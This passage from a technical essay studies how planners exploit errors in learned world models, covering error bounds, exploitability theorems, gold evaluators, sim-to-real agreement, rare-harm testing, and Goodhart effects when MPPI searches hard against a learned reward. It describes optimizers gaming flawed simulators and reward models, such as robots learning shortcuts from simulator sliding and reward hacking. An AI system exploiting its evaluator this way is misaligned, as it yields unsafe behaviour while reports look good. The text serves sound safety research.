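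For the hospital robot, the list might contain one model for each level of friction from 0.2 to 0.6. The robot would begin cautiously, brake a few times on the dry corridor and rule out the low-friction models. It would then reach the wet passage without the models that had made it cautious. This does not contradict the theorem, because each candidate assumed the same friction everywhere and so none was accurate for the whole building. Fulton and Platzer also describe a variant that restores the full list whenever the system starts a new subtask, which would help if the engineers knew to treat the wet passage as a new subtask.

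### A uniform bound over a finite horizon

A uniform bound allows the model some error but limits its size. A convenient measure of this error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. If the model's distribution over next states is within δ of the true one for every state and action, then gold risk exceeds certified risk by at most Hδ over a plan of H steps.

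To see why, run the same policy in the model and in the world side by side, from the same starting state.

1. While both runs have the same history, the policy takes the same action in both. If it acts at random, let both runs use the same random draws.
2. Two distributions within δ of each other share at least 1 − δ of their probability. One can therefore draw the two next states jointly so that they coincide with probability at least 1 − δ.
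3. The runs stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ᴴ, so they part with probability at most 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ, which is never more than Hδ.
4. If they never part, either both runs end unsafely or neither does. An accident that happens in the world but not in the model requires that they parted.

Together these steps give

gold risk ≤ certified risk + 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ ≤ certified risk + Hδ

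The argument does not depend on how the policy was found, so even a planner with a complete list of the model's errors could not push the excess risk above this limit, though it could reach it. For example, if a trapdoor in the world opens with probability δ at each step, and the model has no trapdoor, the excess risk is exactly 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ. The (1 − ε)ⁿ estimate of Dalrymple and colleagues is the same expression with a certified risk of zero, and it is safe to use when ε is a uniform bound of this kind.

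For a plan of 1,000 steps:

| δ, error per step | Hδ | 1 − (1 − δ)ᴴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 63% |

With δ = 0.00001, the certificate is still informative. With δ = 0.001, the simple bound is vacuous because no risk can exceed 100%, and the sharper bound would not satisfy any safety regulator. Even 1% is too much for the hospital, whose limit of 2 collisions per 1,000 deliveries leaves only 1 per 1,000 for model error. To meet that limit, a plan of 1,000 steps would need δ = 0.000001.

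Testing alone can hardly establish such a number. To be 95% confident that an unmodelled event has a probability below one in a million, engineers need about three million trials in which it does not occur, and those trials cover only one action in one state. A bound for all states and actions must rest on a further assumption, such as that nearby states behave alike or that a law of physics applies.

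The argument is a relative of the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh published in 2002 and which limits the error in a policy's total reward. Reward is more sensitive than risk. A run that parts from the model early can lose reward at every later step, so for small errors the limit grows with roughly the square of the horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1, and that a reward t steps ahead counts for γᵗ of its value, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The effective horizon is h = 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible total. The model's estimate of a policy's value is then off by at most

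B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

For h = 1,000, the limit is 9.9 out of a possible 1,000 when δ = 0.00001, and 500 when δ = 0.001. A hundredfold increase in the error δ therefore raises the limit only about fiftyfold.

Total variation suits models with a modest number of distinct states. It is too strict for continuous motion, because a model that predicts a stopping point with certainty and misses by a millimetre is at distance 1 from the truth. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measure the error as a physical distance instead and take its largest value over all states and actions. Their bound multiplies this distance by a factor that depends on how strongly the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes. The measure of this response is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that caused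 it. With L_f, L_r and L_π as the constants for dynamics, reward and policy, the factor is

γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

With γ = 0.9 and L_f = L_r = 1, the factor is 90 for a policy that ignores the state (L_π = 0) and 990 at L_π = 0.1. Above about L_π = 0.11, the bound no longer applies. The guarantee therefore depends on the planner, even though the model's error is uniform. If the search finds policies that react more sharply to the state, the guarantee can stop applying without the model getting any worse.

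Such bounds are usually far too pessimistic. Timor and colleagues compared their bound with the actual error in 525 simulated configurations. The bound held in every one, but in the median case it was about 29 times the actual error on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. A designer cannot count on that margin, because in the most extreme configurations the actual error reached 99.9% of the bound.

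### Why an average bound fails

Most learned models come with nothing better than an average error on held-out data. The side-by-side argument also shows what such a number is worth. Let e(s, a) be the total variation error for action a in state s. At each step the two runs part with a probability of at most e for the current state and action, so

excess risk ≤ the expected sum of e(s, a) over the steps of the plan

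Under a uniform bound, each term is at most δ, so the sum is at most Hδ. An average bound limits the mean of e over the states and actions in the test data, but the sum is over the states and actions that the planner chooses through its policy.

If one step in 100,000 of the robot's test data is a hard stop at the blind corner on a wet floor, and the model is completely wrong there and exact everywhere else, its average error is 0.00001, which gives the 1% limit on excess risk in the table. That limit is correct for the robot's usual driving. But if a planner sends the robot through the corner once on every 1,000-step delivery, the errors along each delivery add up to 1 and the limit rises to 100%, even though the model and its average error on the test data have not changed. The true excess risk may be much lower, since on most evenings nobody stands behind the corner, but the certificate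 no longer rules out any level of excess risk.

For best-of-n search, we can calculate how quickly the protection weakens as n grows. Suppose the test plans and the candidates come from the same source, the planner draws its n candidates independently, and the model is wrong about 1% of the test plans. The model can be wrong about the chosen plan only if it is wrong about at least one candidate, so it is wrong about at most 1 − 0.99ⁿ of chosen plans. This limit is just under 10% for ten candidates and 63% for 100. The wet plans in the hospital example reached the limit because the planner chose one whenever it found one. Planners that refine their candidates over many rounds have no limit this simple.

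Delgrange makes the same complaint about existing methods for estimating a model's error. Many assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored environment, and neither assumption holds once the policy changes. He wants a running estimate of reliability that would also limit how far ahead the agent may plan. This would replace a single average with many local estimates, but each region would still have to be visited before a planner relied on its estimate.

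### Reversed rankings

Error bounds limit how far the model's scores can be from the true values. A planner uses those scores to compare policies, and a model with sizeable errors can still get every comparison right. If a model understated every plan's travel time by a minute, the planner would still pick the fastest plan. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its theory of model exploitation on such comparisons.

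The paper considers a finite number of states and actions, and two sets of dynamics that share the same rewards and starting states. Here one will be the world and the other the model. Write J(π) for the expected total discounted reward of a policy π. The pair is exploitable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) in the world, but J(π′) > J(π) in the model

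In the hospital, π could be taking the long corridor and π′ taking the wet passage, if the reward counts collisions as well as time. Skalse and colleagues had defined reward hacking the same way in 2022, but with two reward functions instead of two sets of dynamics.

A world and a model are trivially unexploitable as a pair if either gives every policy the same value, or if the two rank all policies identically. The main theorem is that every other pair is exploitable on any policy set that contains an open set. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy reachable from it by small enough changes to its action probabilities. This is true of the set of all policies but not of a list of ten plans.

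The proof compares, at each policy, the direction of change that raises the value fastest in the world with the direction that raises it fastest in the model. If these directions differ at some policy, a small change raises one value and lowers the other, and the policies on either side of that change form a reversed pair. Otherwise, the directions agree throughout the open set. Each value is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and if functions of this kind agree in one region, they agree everywhere. The world and the model would then rank all policies identically, which is one of the excluded cases.

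The result still holds when the planner is limited to sensible policies, such as the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one or the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

### How dynamics differ from rewards

The theorem covers reward functions too, and the 2022 impossibility result of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case. Their proof does not work for dynamics. A policy's value is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, because changing a transition changes which states come later. Reward functions can also be negated, scaled and added freely, whereas transition probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

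From any case of model exploitation, one can construct a reward function that produces reward hacking with the same two policies, but the reverse is not always possible. For example, one reward function might give reward for pressing a red button in every state, and another for pressing a blue one. The two functions favor different actions, but neither depends on the next state, so no error in the dynamics could produce the same difference.

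Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite set of policies, apart from a degenerate case that the 2026 paper corrects, a designer can always find a simplified reward function whose ranking differs from the true one, perhaps by treating two unequal policies as equal, but never reverses it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that no such guarantee exists for dynamics and concludes that exploitation persists on finite sets. Its counterexample is less alarming than that conclusion suggests. Under any dynamics, one of its three policies earns the maximum, one earns nothing, and one earns something in between, so every model ranks them correctly. The guarantee fails only because no model gives an imperfect ranking without reversals, and a designer doesn't need one when every model already gives the correct ranking.

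If the model's estimate of each plan's value is off by at most B, it cannot reverse the order of two plans whose true values differ by more than 2B. A designer may therefore avoid exploitation altogether by offering the planner only a few plans whose true values are more than 2B apart, but this gives up most of what a powerful planner is for.

### Small reversals and the safe horizon

Because tiny reversals hardly matter, the paper also defines a graded version. A pair is ε-exploitable if π beats π′ by more than ε in the world while π′ beats π by more than ε in the model. (This ε is an amount of reward, not a probability of error.) By the tight simulation lemma, each value is off by at most B, and adding the two gaps shows that they cannot both exceed B. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives the safe horizon, the longest effective horizon at which the pair cannot be ε-exploitable:

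safe horizon = [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

If the tolerance ε is 1, the maximum reward for a single step, and δ is 0.001, the square root is √4,000 ≈ 63.2 and the safe horizon is 65.2/2, or about 33 steps. With δ = 0.00001, it is about 317 steps. A model a hundred times as accurate allows planning only about ten times as far, because the safe horizon grows roughly with √(ε/δ).

No better formula is possible without more information about the model. In the paper's worst case, an agent receives a reward of 1 per step while it stays in a good state. One action always keeps it there, the other moves it to a state with no reward with probability δ, and the model swaps the two actions. At an effective horizon of 1,000 with δ = 0.001, the planner picks a policy worth about 500 over one worth 1,000, although each prediction is off by only one part in a thousand. A robot whose model confuses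 a wet passage with a dry one faces much the same problem.

### What the theorem leaves open

A proof that a reversed pair exists does not show how large the reversal is. The paper examines two exploitable pairs in a toy problem with three states and a maximum value of 10. In one, the dynamics differed by up to δ = 0.81, and the largest reversal was 0.66. In the other, they differed by up to 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The theoretical limits were 8.79 and 8.52, respectively. The amount of model error was a poor predictor of the reversal's size, and even of which case would be worse.

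The theorem also does not imply that a planner will find a harmful pair. It applies to policies close to the best one, but any two policies whose true values lie within 0.1 of the best differ by at most 0.1, so choosing the worse of the two loses at most that much. The reward version applies to imperfect proxies like those of Gao and colleagues, and their gold scores still rose a long way before they fell. Experiments are needed to find when an optimizer starts to lose true value, because that depends on how it searches and where the model's errors lie. The paper lists its all-or-nothing definition and its restriction to finite states and actions among its limitations.

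Unexploitability also differs from what a safety certificate requires, because a regulator limits a plan's risk, not its rank among other plans. A model that reports a tenth of the true risk for every plan ranks the plans perfectly by safety and is therefore unexploitable in that respect, but it would approve plans with up to ten times the permitted risk. Conversely, a model might wrongly rank a plan that causes 0.2 collisions per 1,000 deliveries as safer than one that causes 0.1, but both plans are well within the hospital's limit of 2.

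## Choosing the gold evaluator: better simulators and real trials

An error in the gold evaluator distorts the measured excess risk as much as an error in the world model does. A gold evaluator for this experiment has to meet three conditions:

1. It is more accurate than the certified world model about the plans that a strong planner picks, and about the outcomes that the safety limit covers.
2. Where it is wrong, it is wrong about different plans from the world model.
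3. The experimenter never uses its scores to choose a plan or to decide when to stop searching.

A simulator can produce realistic images and still be inaccurate. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) holds that a world model used to evaluate robot policies should preserve their real ranking, success rates and risk profile. The risk profile matters most for a safety certificate. A hospital simulator with realistic images could still be useless as a gold evaluator if it left out wet floors, because it could not measure the risk they pose.

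The ban on choosing plans by their gold scores prevents an upward bias in the reported score. Suppose an experimenter scores ten equally good plans, each from a different search length, with a standard error of 2 points, and reports the highest score. That score will be about 3 points too high on average, because the highest of ten noisy scores is usually a lucky one. Scoring that plan again in fresh runs removes the bias, but the experimenter has still used gold scores to choose the plan, so the result no longer describes a planner that had only the world model.

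### Errors that both evaluators share

Suppose the world model overrates a plan's chance of success by 5 percentage points, and the gold simulator overrates it by 3 points for the same reason. The measured gap is then 5 − 3 = 2 points, so the experimenter misses 3 of the 5 points of error. The measured gap is always the world model's error minus the gold evaluator's error, and the experimenter cannot tell from the two scores alone how much error they share.

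Errors that only the gold evaluator makes are less harmful. If it underrates the plan by 2 points, the measured gap is 7 instead of 5. But the planner has no access to the gold scores, so it cannot select for these errors, and they tend to average out over many plans. If the gold evaluator is off by the same amount for every plan, that amount cancels when the experimenter measures only how the gap grows with longer search.

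The planner selects for errors that the world model shares with the gold simulator. The world model's error is the sum of a shared part, s, and an unshared part, u. If s, u and the true score are independent and normally distributed, and s and u average zero, then picking highly rated plans raises s and u, on average, in proportion to their variances. When s has three-fifths of their combined variance, an average of three-fifths of the world model's overestimate is missing from the measured gap at every search length. The gap still grows with longer search, but more slowly than the full overestimate.

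Shared errors can also hide overoptimization completely. Suppose a longer search lowers the true success rate from 80% to 77%, while the shared error of the chosen plans rises from 0 to 4 points. The gold score then rises from 80% to 81% when it should fall.

Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by treating their gold reward model as correct, so their curves don't measure how far that model is from what people want. An experimenter can also treat a simulator as correct by definition. The curves then show how planners exploit the differences between two simulators, which is useful to know, but they don't measure the excess risk in a real hospital.

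### Three kinds of gold evaluator

The easiest gold evaluator to obtain is a finer version of the simulator that served as the world model. If the coarse version updates the robot's position ten times a second and the finer one a thousand times, the finer one will detect collisions between coarse updates. This makes it a good test of whether planners exploit approximations, but it omits everything the original omits. Both versions of the hospital simulator would set the friction to 0.6, so the measured excess risk from wet floors would be zero however long the planner searched.

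A simulator is more likely to include the wet floor if a second team builds it with a different physics engine and takes its own measurements. Wang and colleagues say the value of a simulated evaluation depends on whether the evaluator is sufficiently independent of the system it tests and whether its conditions cover the situations that system will encounter. They also warn of common-mode failure, in which components built on the same data or internal representations fail together. Even separate teams are less independent if they train their models on the same public robot videos.

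Physical trials depend least on a model, but they can still share its errors. If the hospital ran its trial deliveries in the afternoon, before the cleaner arrived, the results would support the model's assumption of a dry floor, which is wrong in the evening. Trials are also slow. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation programs by sending a small wheeled robot along 15 routes three times with each program. The 405 runs took about 6 minutes each, for a total of 40.5 hours, and a person had to watch throughout. The same comparison took less than a minute in simulation.

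| Gold evaluator | Cost | Repeatability | Likely blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer version of the same simulator | Extra computing time | Exact, with the same random seed | Everything the original leaves out |
| Independently built simulator | A second engineering project, then computing time | Exact, with the same random seed | Assumptions and data common to both teams, and its own new mistakes |
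| Physical trials | Minutes of robot and staff time per run | Approximate | Conditions missing from the trial site, and harms too dangerous to stage |

A practical compromise is to score most plans in an independent simulator and repeat a random sample of them on the robot. The sample gives an estimate of the simulator's error, including the error it shares with the world model.

### How well simulators agree with robots

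Robotics researchers have often compared simulators with reality, mainly because they want to replace slow real trials. They run the same policies in both and report how well the success rates match. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the paired scores fit a straight line, and the Spearman correlation compares only the rankings. Each is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when the scores are unrelated.

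Conventional simulators vary a great deal in how well they match real trials, so an independent simulator may still not be good enough to serve as the gold evaluator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The policies attempted nine tabletop tasks in 11,800 simulated runs and 1,115 real ones, while the researchers changed the lighting, the layout, the wording of the instruction or the objects. Three simulators, each built on a different physics engine, produced rankings whose average Spearman correlations with the real rankings were 0.700 (REALM), 0.575 (VLA-Arena) and 0.400 (SIMPLER). VLA-Arena's ranking matched the real one exactly when only the wording changed, but had no correlation with it when the visual conditions changed.

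These figures are rough. With only five policies, swapping two adjacent policies in a perfect ranking lowers the Spearman correlation to 0.9. Each real success rate also comes from only about 45 runs, which gives a standard error of around 7 percentage points for a policy that succeeds half the time.

Training the policies briefly inside REALM raised its average correlation from 0.700 to 0.875. But when that training used 20 demonstrations per task instead of 10, the pattern of which changes hurt the policies most matched reality less well than it did without training. The adapted experiment can't use this remedy, because a policy trained in the gold simulator could learn to exploit that simulator too.

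Some papers on learned simulators now report much closer agreement with real trials. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a video model that generates what a robot's cameras would show after each action. They ran eight policies from RoboArena, a leaderboard of real-robot trials, in this model, starting from camera images of the real trials. A vision-language model scored 4,186 simulated attempts on a scale from 0 to 5. The policies' average scores correlated with the leaderboard at 0.989 (Pearson) and 0.970 (Spearman). The comparison took 100 hours on an H100 data-centre chip, or about 86 seconds per attempt.

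Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images into scenes such as a spacecraft and a nuclear facility. No robot ran in those places, so they still compared the simulated results with the ordinary leaderboard, and found a correlation of 0.970. The simulated ranking therefore barely changed in the new scenes. This could be because the policies would rank the same way there, or because the model's predictions don't reflect what makes a spacecraft different.

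*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compared a video model's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy on five tasks. To test the best version in unfamiliar scenes, the team added distracting toys, changed the background or swapped the object to be handled, first in edited images and then with real props. Predicted and real success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 across these changes. The model correctly predicted that a new object would lower the success rate most, but its predicted rates were too low throughout. The episodes lasted only 8 seconds, and objects in the generated video sometimes appeared from nowhere when the gripper touched something.

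A simulator's results can correlate highly with reality even when its risk estimates are far off. For example, a simulator that adds 10 percentage points to every policy's success rate has a Pearson correlation of 1 with reality. In *BWM* (2026), the success rates of five policies in Ctrl-World, a learned robot simulator, had a correlation of 0.986 with those in a physics simulator. In *PiL-World* (2026), which used other tasks and real robots, Ctrl-World's success rates were off by an average of 63.2 percentage points. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a high correlation on one benchmark did not guarantee a small error on the other.

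*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also found strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in the simulator than on the robot. The paper argues that the simulator is still useful despite this bias, because a policy that does much better in simulation is probably better in reality. That is reasonable for choosing a policy, but a safety limit applies to the level of risk, and this bias would distort estimates of that level. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), on a surgical robot, therefore also reports the mean bias error, the average of simulated success minus real success.

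The errors may also be largest for the outcomes that matter most to safety. *DreamTrue* (2026) gave several video models 240 action sequences and compared the predicted outcomes with those from a physics simulator. The older models often showed a failed grasp as a success. The line fitted to their results implies that they would predict an 8.7% success rate for a policy that never succeeds. Making a model more pessimistic does not fully fix this. In *World Models Dream of Success* (2026), training on fresh failures lowered optimism by 12.4 points, but the model also gave lower values to actions that worked.

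### Policies optimized against the simulator

None of the eight policies in *RoboWorld* had trained inside the video model that scored them, and the Google DeepMind policies had learned from human-operated robots, so nothing had pushed these policies towards the simulators' errors. In the hospital, where 1% of certified plans are wet, an inspector who tested 20 of them at random would have an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing no wet plan, although a long search nearly always ends in one.

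The older study by Kadian and colleagues is closer to the case that matters, because it tested nine navigation programs that had each trained in simulation by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. Nearly all of them succeeded almost every time in a simulated copy of the test room, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two was only 0.18. The simulator let a robot that hit an obstacle slide along it, and programs had learned to take shortcuts this way, but the real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

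Three of the nine programs had trained with sliding allowed. The simulator overrated them by an average of 0.16 on a 0-to-1 score that combines success with a short path, compared with 0.08 for the other six. Model exploitation would produce this pattern, but the sample is tiny and the two groups also trained with different amounts of simulated motor noise.

Kadian and colleagues then searched for the simulator settings that best matched the real runs. Turning off sliding and motor noise raised the correlation between simulated and real success to 0.844. This is not an independent test, because they chose the settings using the same real runs. The correlation was also measured only on the old programs, and new ones trained in the repaired simulator might have exploited another flaw.

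*WoVR* (2026) describes the same danger in learned simulators. When errors build up over a long imagined run, the model may predict a success that would not happen in reality, and reinforcement learning will then reward the policy for it. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating simulators under adversarial or optimization-heavy use.

Agreement on ordinary policies is still a sensible entry requirement for a gold simulator. The planner does not optimize against the gold scores, but its optimized plans may lead to situations where nobody has checked the gold simulator, so the physical trials that validate it should include plans from the longest searches.

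### The cost of measuring rare harm

If a plan causes harm with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no harm in m independent runs is (1 − p)ᵐ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ᵐ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

Showing that a risk is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. At 6 minutes each, they would occupy one robot for 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour days. At *RoboWorld*'s speed, they would take about 720 hours on one chip. If one run fails, the limit rises to about 4.7/m, so the experimenter needs about 47,000 runs. A curve requires repeating these runs at several search lengths.

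The zero-failure rule also often fails acceptable systems. Under the hospital's limit of 2 collisions per 1,000 deliveries, it requires about 1,500 runs without a collision. A robot whose true risk is the certified 1 in 1,000 would pass only 22% of the time. With 6,000 runs, the experimenter could accept up to six collisions and still be 95% confident that the risk is below the limit. The same robot would pass that test about 61% of the time.

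High failure rates take far fewer trials to detect. Wet plans end in a collision on 1 delivery in 20, so 60 trials of a wet plan have a 95% chance of producing at least one collision. A modest number of physical runs can therefore refute a badly wrong certificate, even though it cannot confirm one that promises a very low risk.

It also helps to measure something more informative than collisions. A single braking test on the wet floor, with nobody in the passage, would show that the robot needs three times the predicted distance to stop. The test would not measure the collision rate, which also depends on how often people step out.

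### Getting more information from each run

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test, then corrects the failure rate to match real conditions. The experimenter draws conditions from a distribution q instead of the real distribution p and weights each failure by p/q. Suppose a person steps out at the blind corner on 1 delivery in 20. If the experimenter stages this with a dummy in every run, each collision counts as one-twentieth of a collision. Showing that collisions at the corner happen on fewer than 1 delivery in 10,000 then takes about 1,500 clean runs instead of 30,000.

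The saving depends on knowing the real frequency. If people step out on 1 delivery in 10, the true limit is twice as high as the calculated one. The staged runs give no estimate of collisions elsewhere in the building. More generally, the estimate is too low on average if q leaves out a situation in which the plan can fail. If q includes that situation only very rarely, most experiments won't contain it and will underestimate the risk, while the few that do will greatly overestimate it. Drawing a tenth of the runs from the ordinary distribution keeps every weight at or below 10 but gives up some of the saving.

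Choosing q with the certified world model is especially risky. The model does not simulate wet floors, so the extra tests would go to hazards the engineers already knew about.

A failure search looks for the conditions in which a fixed plan does worst. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes containing hazards, ran a policy in their video model and looked for unsafe behaviour. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand with its gripper when told to grab a red block quickly. In another, it closed a laptop on a pair of scissors. They reproduced these scenes with real props and saw the same behaviour.

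Such a search can find failures in a few hundred runs that random testing would miss in many thousands, but it doesn't measure the probability of harm. The share of searched scenes that end in harm overstates the risk, because the search favors dangerous scenes. Finding no failure doesn't put an upper limit on the risk either, since the search may have been weak or the simulator may not model the hazard. The experimenter should also fix the plan before the search begins, because a planner that can revise its plan after each failure is using the gold evaluator to choose the plan.

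SureSim, the method in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), combines many simulated runs with a few real ones. The experimenter picks some of the test scenes at random, runs the real robot in them too, and uses the differences between real and simulated results to correct the simulator's average. The resulting confidence interval is valid even if the simulator is biased, but it is much narrower than one from the real trials alone only when the simulator can predict which runs will fail. If all the real collisions came from a wet floor that the simulator lacked, the simulated runs would add almost no information about them, and the experimenter would need nearly as many real trials as without the simulator.

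## Measuring how hard a planner searches

A gold evaluator supplies the values on the vertical axis of an overoptimization curve. The horizontal axis is optimization pressure, which has no standard unit for planners. In the hospital example, the pressure was the number of candidate plans. But most planners do more than pick the best plan from a random batch, and each kind has its own settings for how hard it searches.

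### Four planners and their controls

The hospital robot used best-of-n search, which roboticists call random shooting. *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* (Honda, 2025) describes it as a single round of sampling with no later refinement. The number of plans drawn, n, sets how hard the planner searches. The n needed to find a good plan grows exponentially with the number of choices in the plan. If a random draw gets each of five independent choices right one time in ten, only one plan in 100,000 gets all five right.

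The cross-entropy method (CEM) uses its samples more efficiently by drawing them in rounds. *LeWorldModel* (2026) gives the steps:

1. Draw a batch of plans from a normal distribution.
2. Predict the cost of each plan with the world model. (A cost is a score for which lower is better.)
3. Keep the cheapest few, known as the elites.
4. Fit the mean and spread of the distribution to the elites, and draw the next batch from it.

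After the last round, the planner returns the mean of the distribution. The version in *Sample-Efficient and Smooth Cross-Entropy Method Model Predictive Control Using Deterministic Samples* (2025) returns the best plan from the final elites instead. CEM's three controls are the number of samples per round, the share that become elites, and the number of rounds. Tian and colleagues, for example, kept 30 elites out of 300 samples and executed the plan after each of 30 rounds.

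A planner that runs more rounds of CEM does not always search harder. Suppose the predicted cost falls steadily as the robot takes a corner faster. The first batch has speeds around 1 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s, and the best tenth become elites. With plenty of samples, the mean speed is 1.35 m/s after one round, 1.59 after five and 1.60 after thirty. The standard deviation shrinks by 59% in each round, so the mean soon stops moving. When CEM has to choose many actions at once, each round narrows down the plan less, and later rounds matter more.

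Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) averages its plans instead of picking the best. It draws K plans around the previous one, predicts the cost J of each, and takes their weighted average. In *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017), the weight of plan i is

wᵢ = exp(−Jᵢ/λ) / Σₖ exp(−Jₖ/λ)

The planner executes the first action of the average plan, observes the new state and starts again. The temperature λ sets the strength of the search, and a lower temperature means a harder search. Here are the weights for three plans with costs of 1, 2 and 4:

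| Temperature λ | Weight at cost 1 | Weight at cost 2 | Weight at cost 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| 1 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

As the temperature λ approaches zero, MPPI becomes best-of-n search. At very high temperatures, it ignores the costs and takes a plain average of the samples. *Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (2026) notes that λ has to go to zero over repeated rounds for the planner to reach the true optimum. Doubling every cost has the same effect as halving λ, so a value of λ is meaningful only alongside the units of cost. Averaging is also hazardous because the average of a swerve to the left and a swerve to the right around an obstacle goes straight into it.

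MPPI and CEM weight plans in ways that are limiting cases of a single rule. In *Variational Inference MPC using Tsallis Divergence*, Wang, So and colleagues (2021) give every plan whose cost J is below a threshold γ a weight proportional to (1 − J/γ) to the power 1/(r − 1), and every other plan a weight of zero. For very large r, all plans below the threshold count equally, as CEM's elites do. As r approaches 1, with γ adjusted to match, the weights become MPPI's exponential ones. At r = 2, the weight falls linearly with cost, reaching zero at the threshold.

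Gradient search adjusts a plan directly instead of ranking random samples. In *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) start from random actions, run them through the model and measure the squared distance between the predicted final state and the goal. They then calculate how a small change in each action would alter that distance, shift all the actions slightly in the direction that reduces it, and repeat. The main control is the number of steps. The step size also matters, but a step that is too large overshoots. *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020) adds a third control, the number of starting plans, and tries a hybrid that takes gradient steps within each round of CEM.

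Gradient search only works if the model is differentiable, as neural networks usually are. It may also be particularly good at finding a model's errors. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) warns that gradients in models learned from images can be brittle or adversarial, letting the optimizer exploit the model's sensitivities rather than real physics.

### Searching against a learned reward

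Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, measured what happens when MPPI searches harder against a reward model trained on preference labels. They planned with the simulator's true dynamics, so the planner predicted the result of every plan correctly and could only make mistakes in scoring it. Their preprint is an intermediate case between the 2022 language-model experiment, which had no planner, and the adapted design, in which the dynamics are the part that may be wrong.

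The planner starts from a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, which serves as the reference policy. At every step, the planner adds random noise to the policy's proposed actions to generate 256 plans of 20 steps each. The reward model, which Bakshi and Bose call the scorer, is a small neural network that predicts each plan's return, or total reward. MPPI weights the plans according to these predictions. The gold score is the true return of the whole episode. Gentle search uses λ = 3, and hard search uses λ = 0.01.

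The tasks include two simulated walkers, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a simulated robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate. For the walkers, the scorers learned from 2,000 comparisons made by crowd workers. For the arm, they learned from comparisons made either by a noisy artificial teacher or by the two researchers, who did not know the true returns.

| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
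|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Drawer, 500 artificial labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Plate, 500 artificial labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

Hard search against a learned scorer did worse than gentle search in every row, and worse than not planning. With the true reward, hard search beat the cloned policy on every task except Hopper, so most of the damage came from the scorer. Hopper is weaker evidence for this because its return fell from 575 to 396 as the search got harder, even with the true reward. The walker tended to fall over after the end of the planner's 20-step horizon, so the planner didn't account for those falls.

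The human labels gave the worst result. The cloned policy opened the drawer in 10 of 10 runs, but hard search against the scorer trained on one researcher's 300 labels opened it in 0 of 20. The arm pulled about 10 cm short of the handle. Yet the labels agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs the researcher decided.

The trouble seems to come from the 55 pairs that the researcher marked "can't tell". When Bakshi and Bose ordered all 300 pairs by their true returns, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. Dropping 55 random pairs gave the same result, but when they dropped the 55 undecided pairs, the drawer never opened. The planner has to choose between plans that are nearly alike, and those were the comparisons the researcher could not make. The human labels did better on the plate, where hard search scored 1,066 with them and 499 with artificial labels on the same pairs.

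### A limit on the loss from selection

Bakshi and Bose prove a simple lemma about how far the true gain from a search can fall short of the predicted gain. Take the 256 plans in front of the planner at one moment. Without search, each has a weight of 1/256. Let wᵢ be the factor by which the planner multiplies the weight of plan i. The distance it has moved is then

s = √χ² = √(average of (wᵢ − 1)²)

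Let eᵢ be the scorer's error on plan i, and σₑ the standard deviation of these errors across the 256 plans. The gain from searching is the weighted average return minus the plain average. The lemma states that

|true gain − predicted gain| ≤ σₑ · s

This follows from writing the difference between the two gains as the average of (wᵢ − 1)(eᵢ − ē), where ē is the average error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the product of the root-mean-square sizes of the two factors, which are s and σₑ. An error that is the same for every plan drops out because it doesn't affect which plan looks best.

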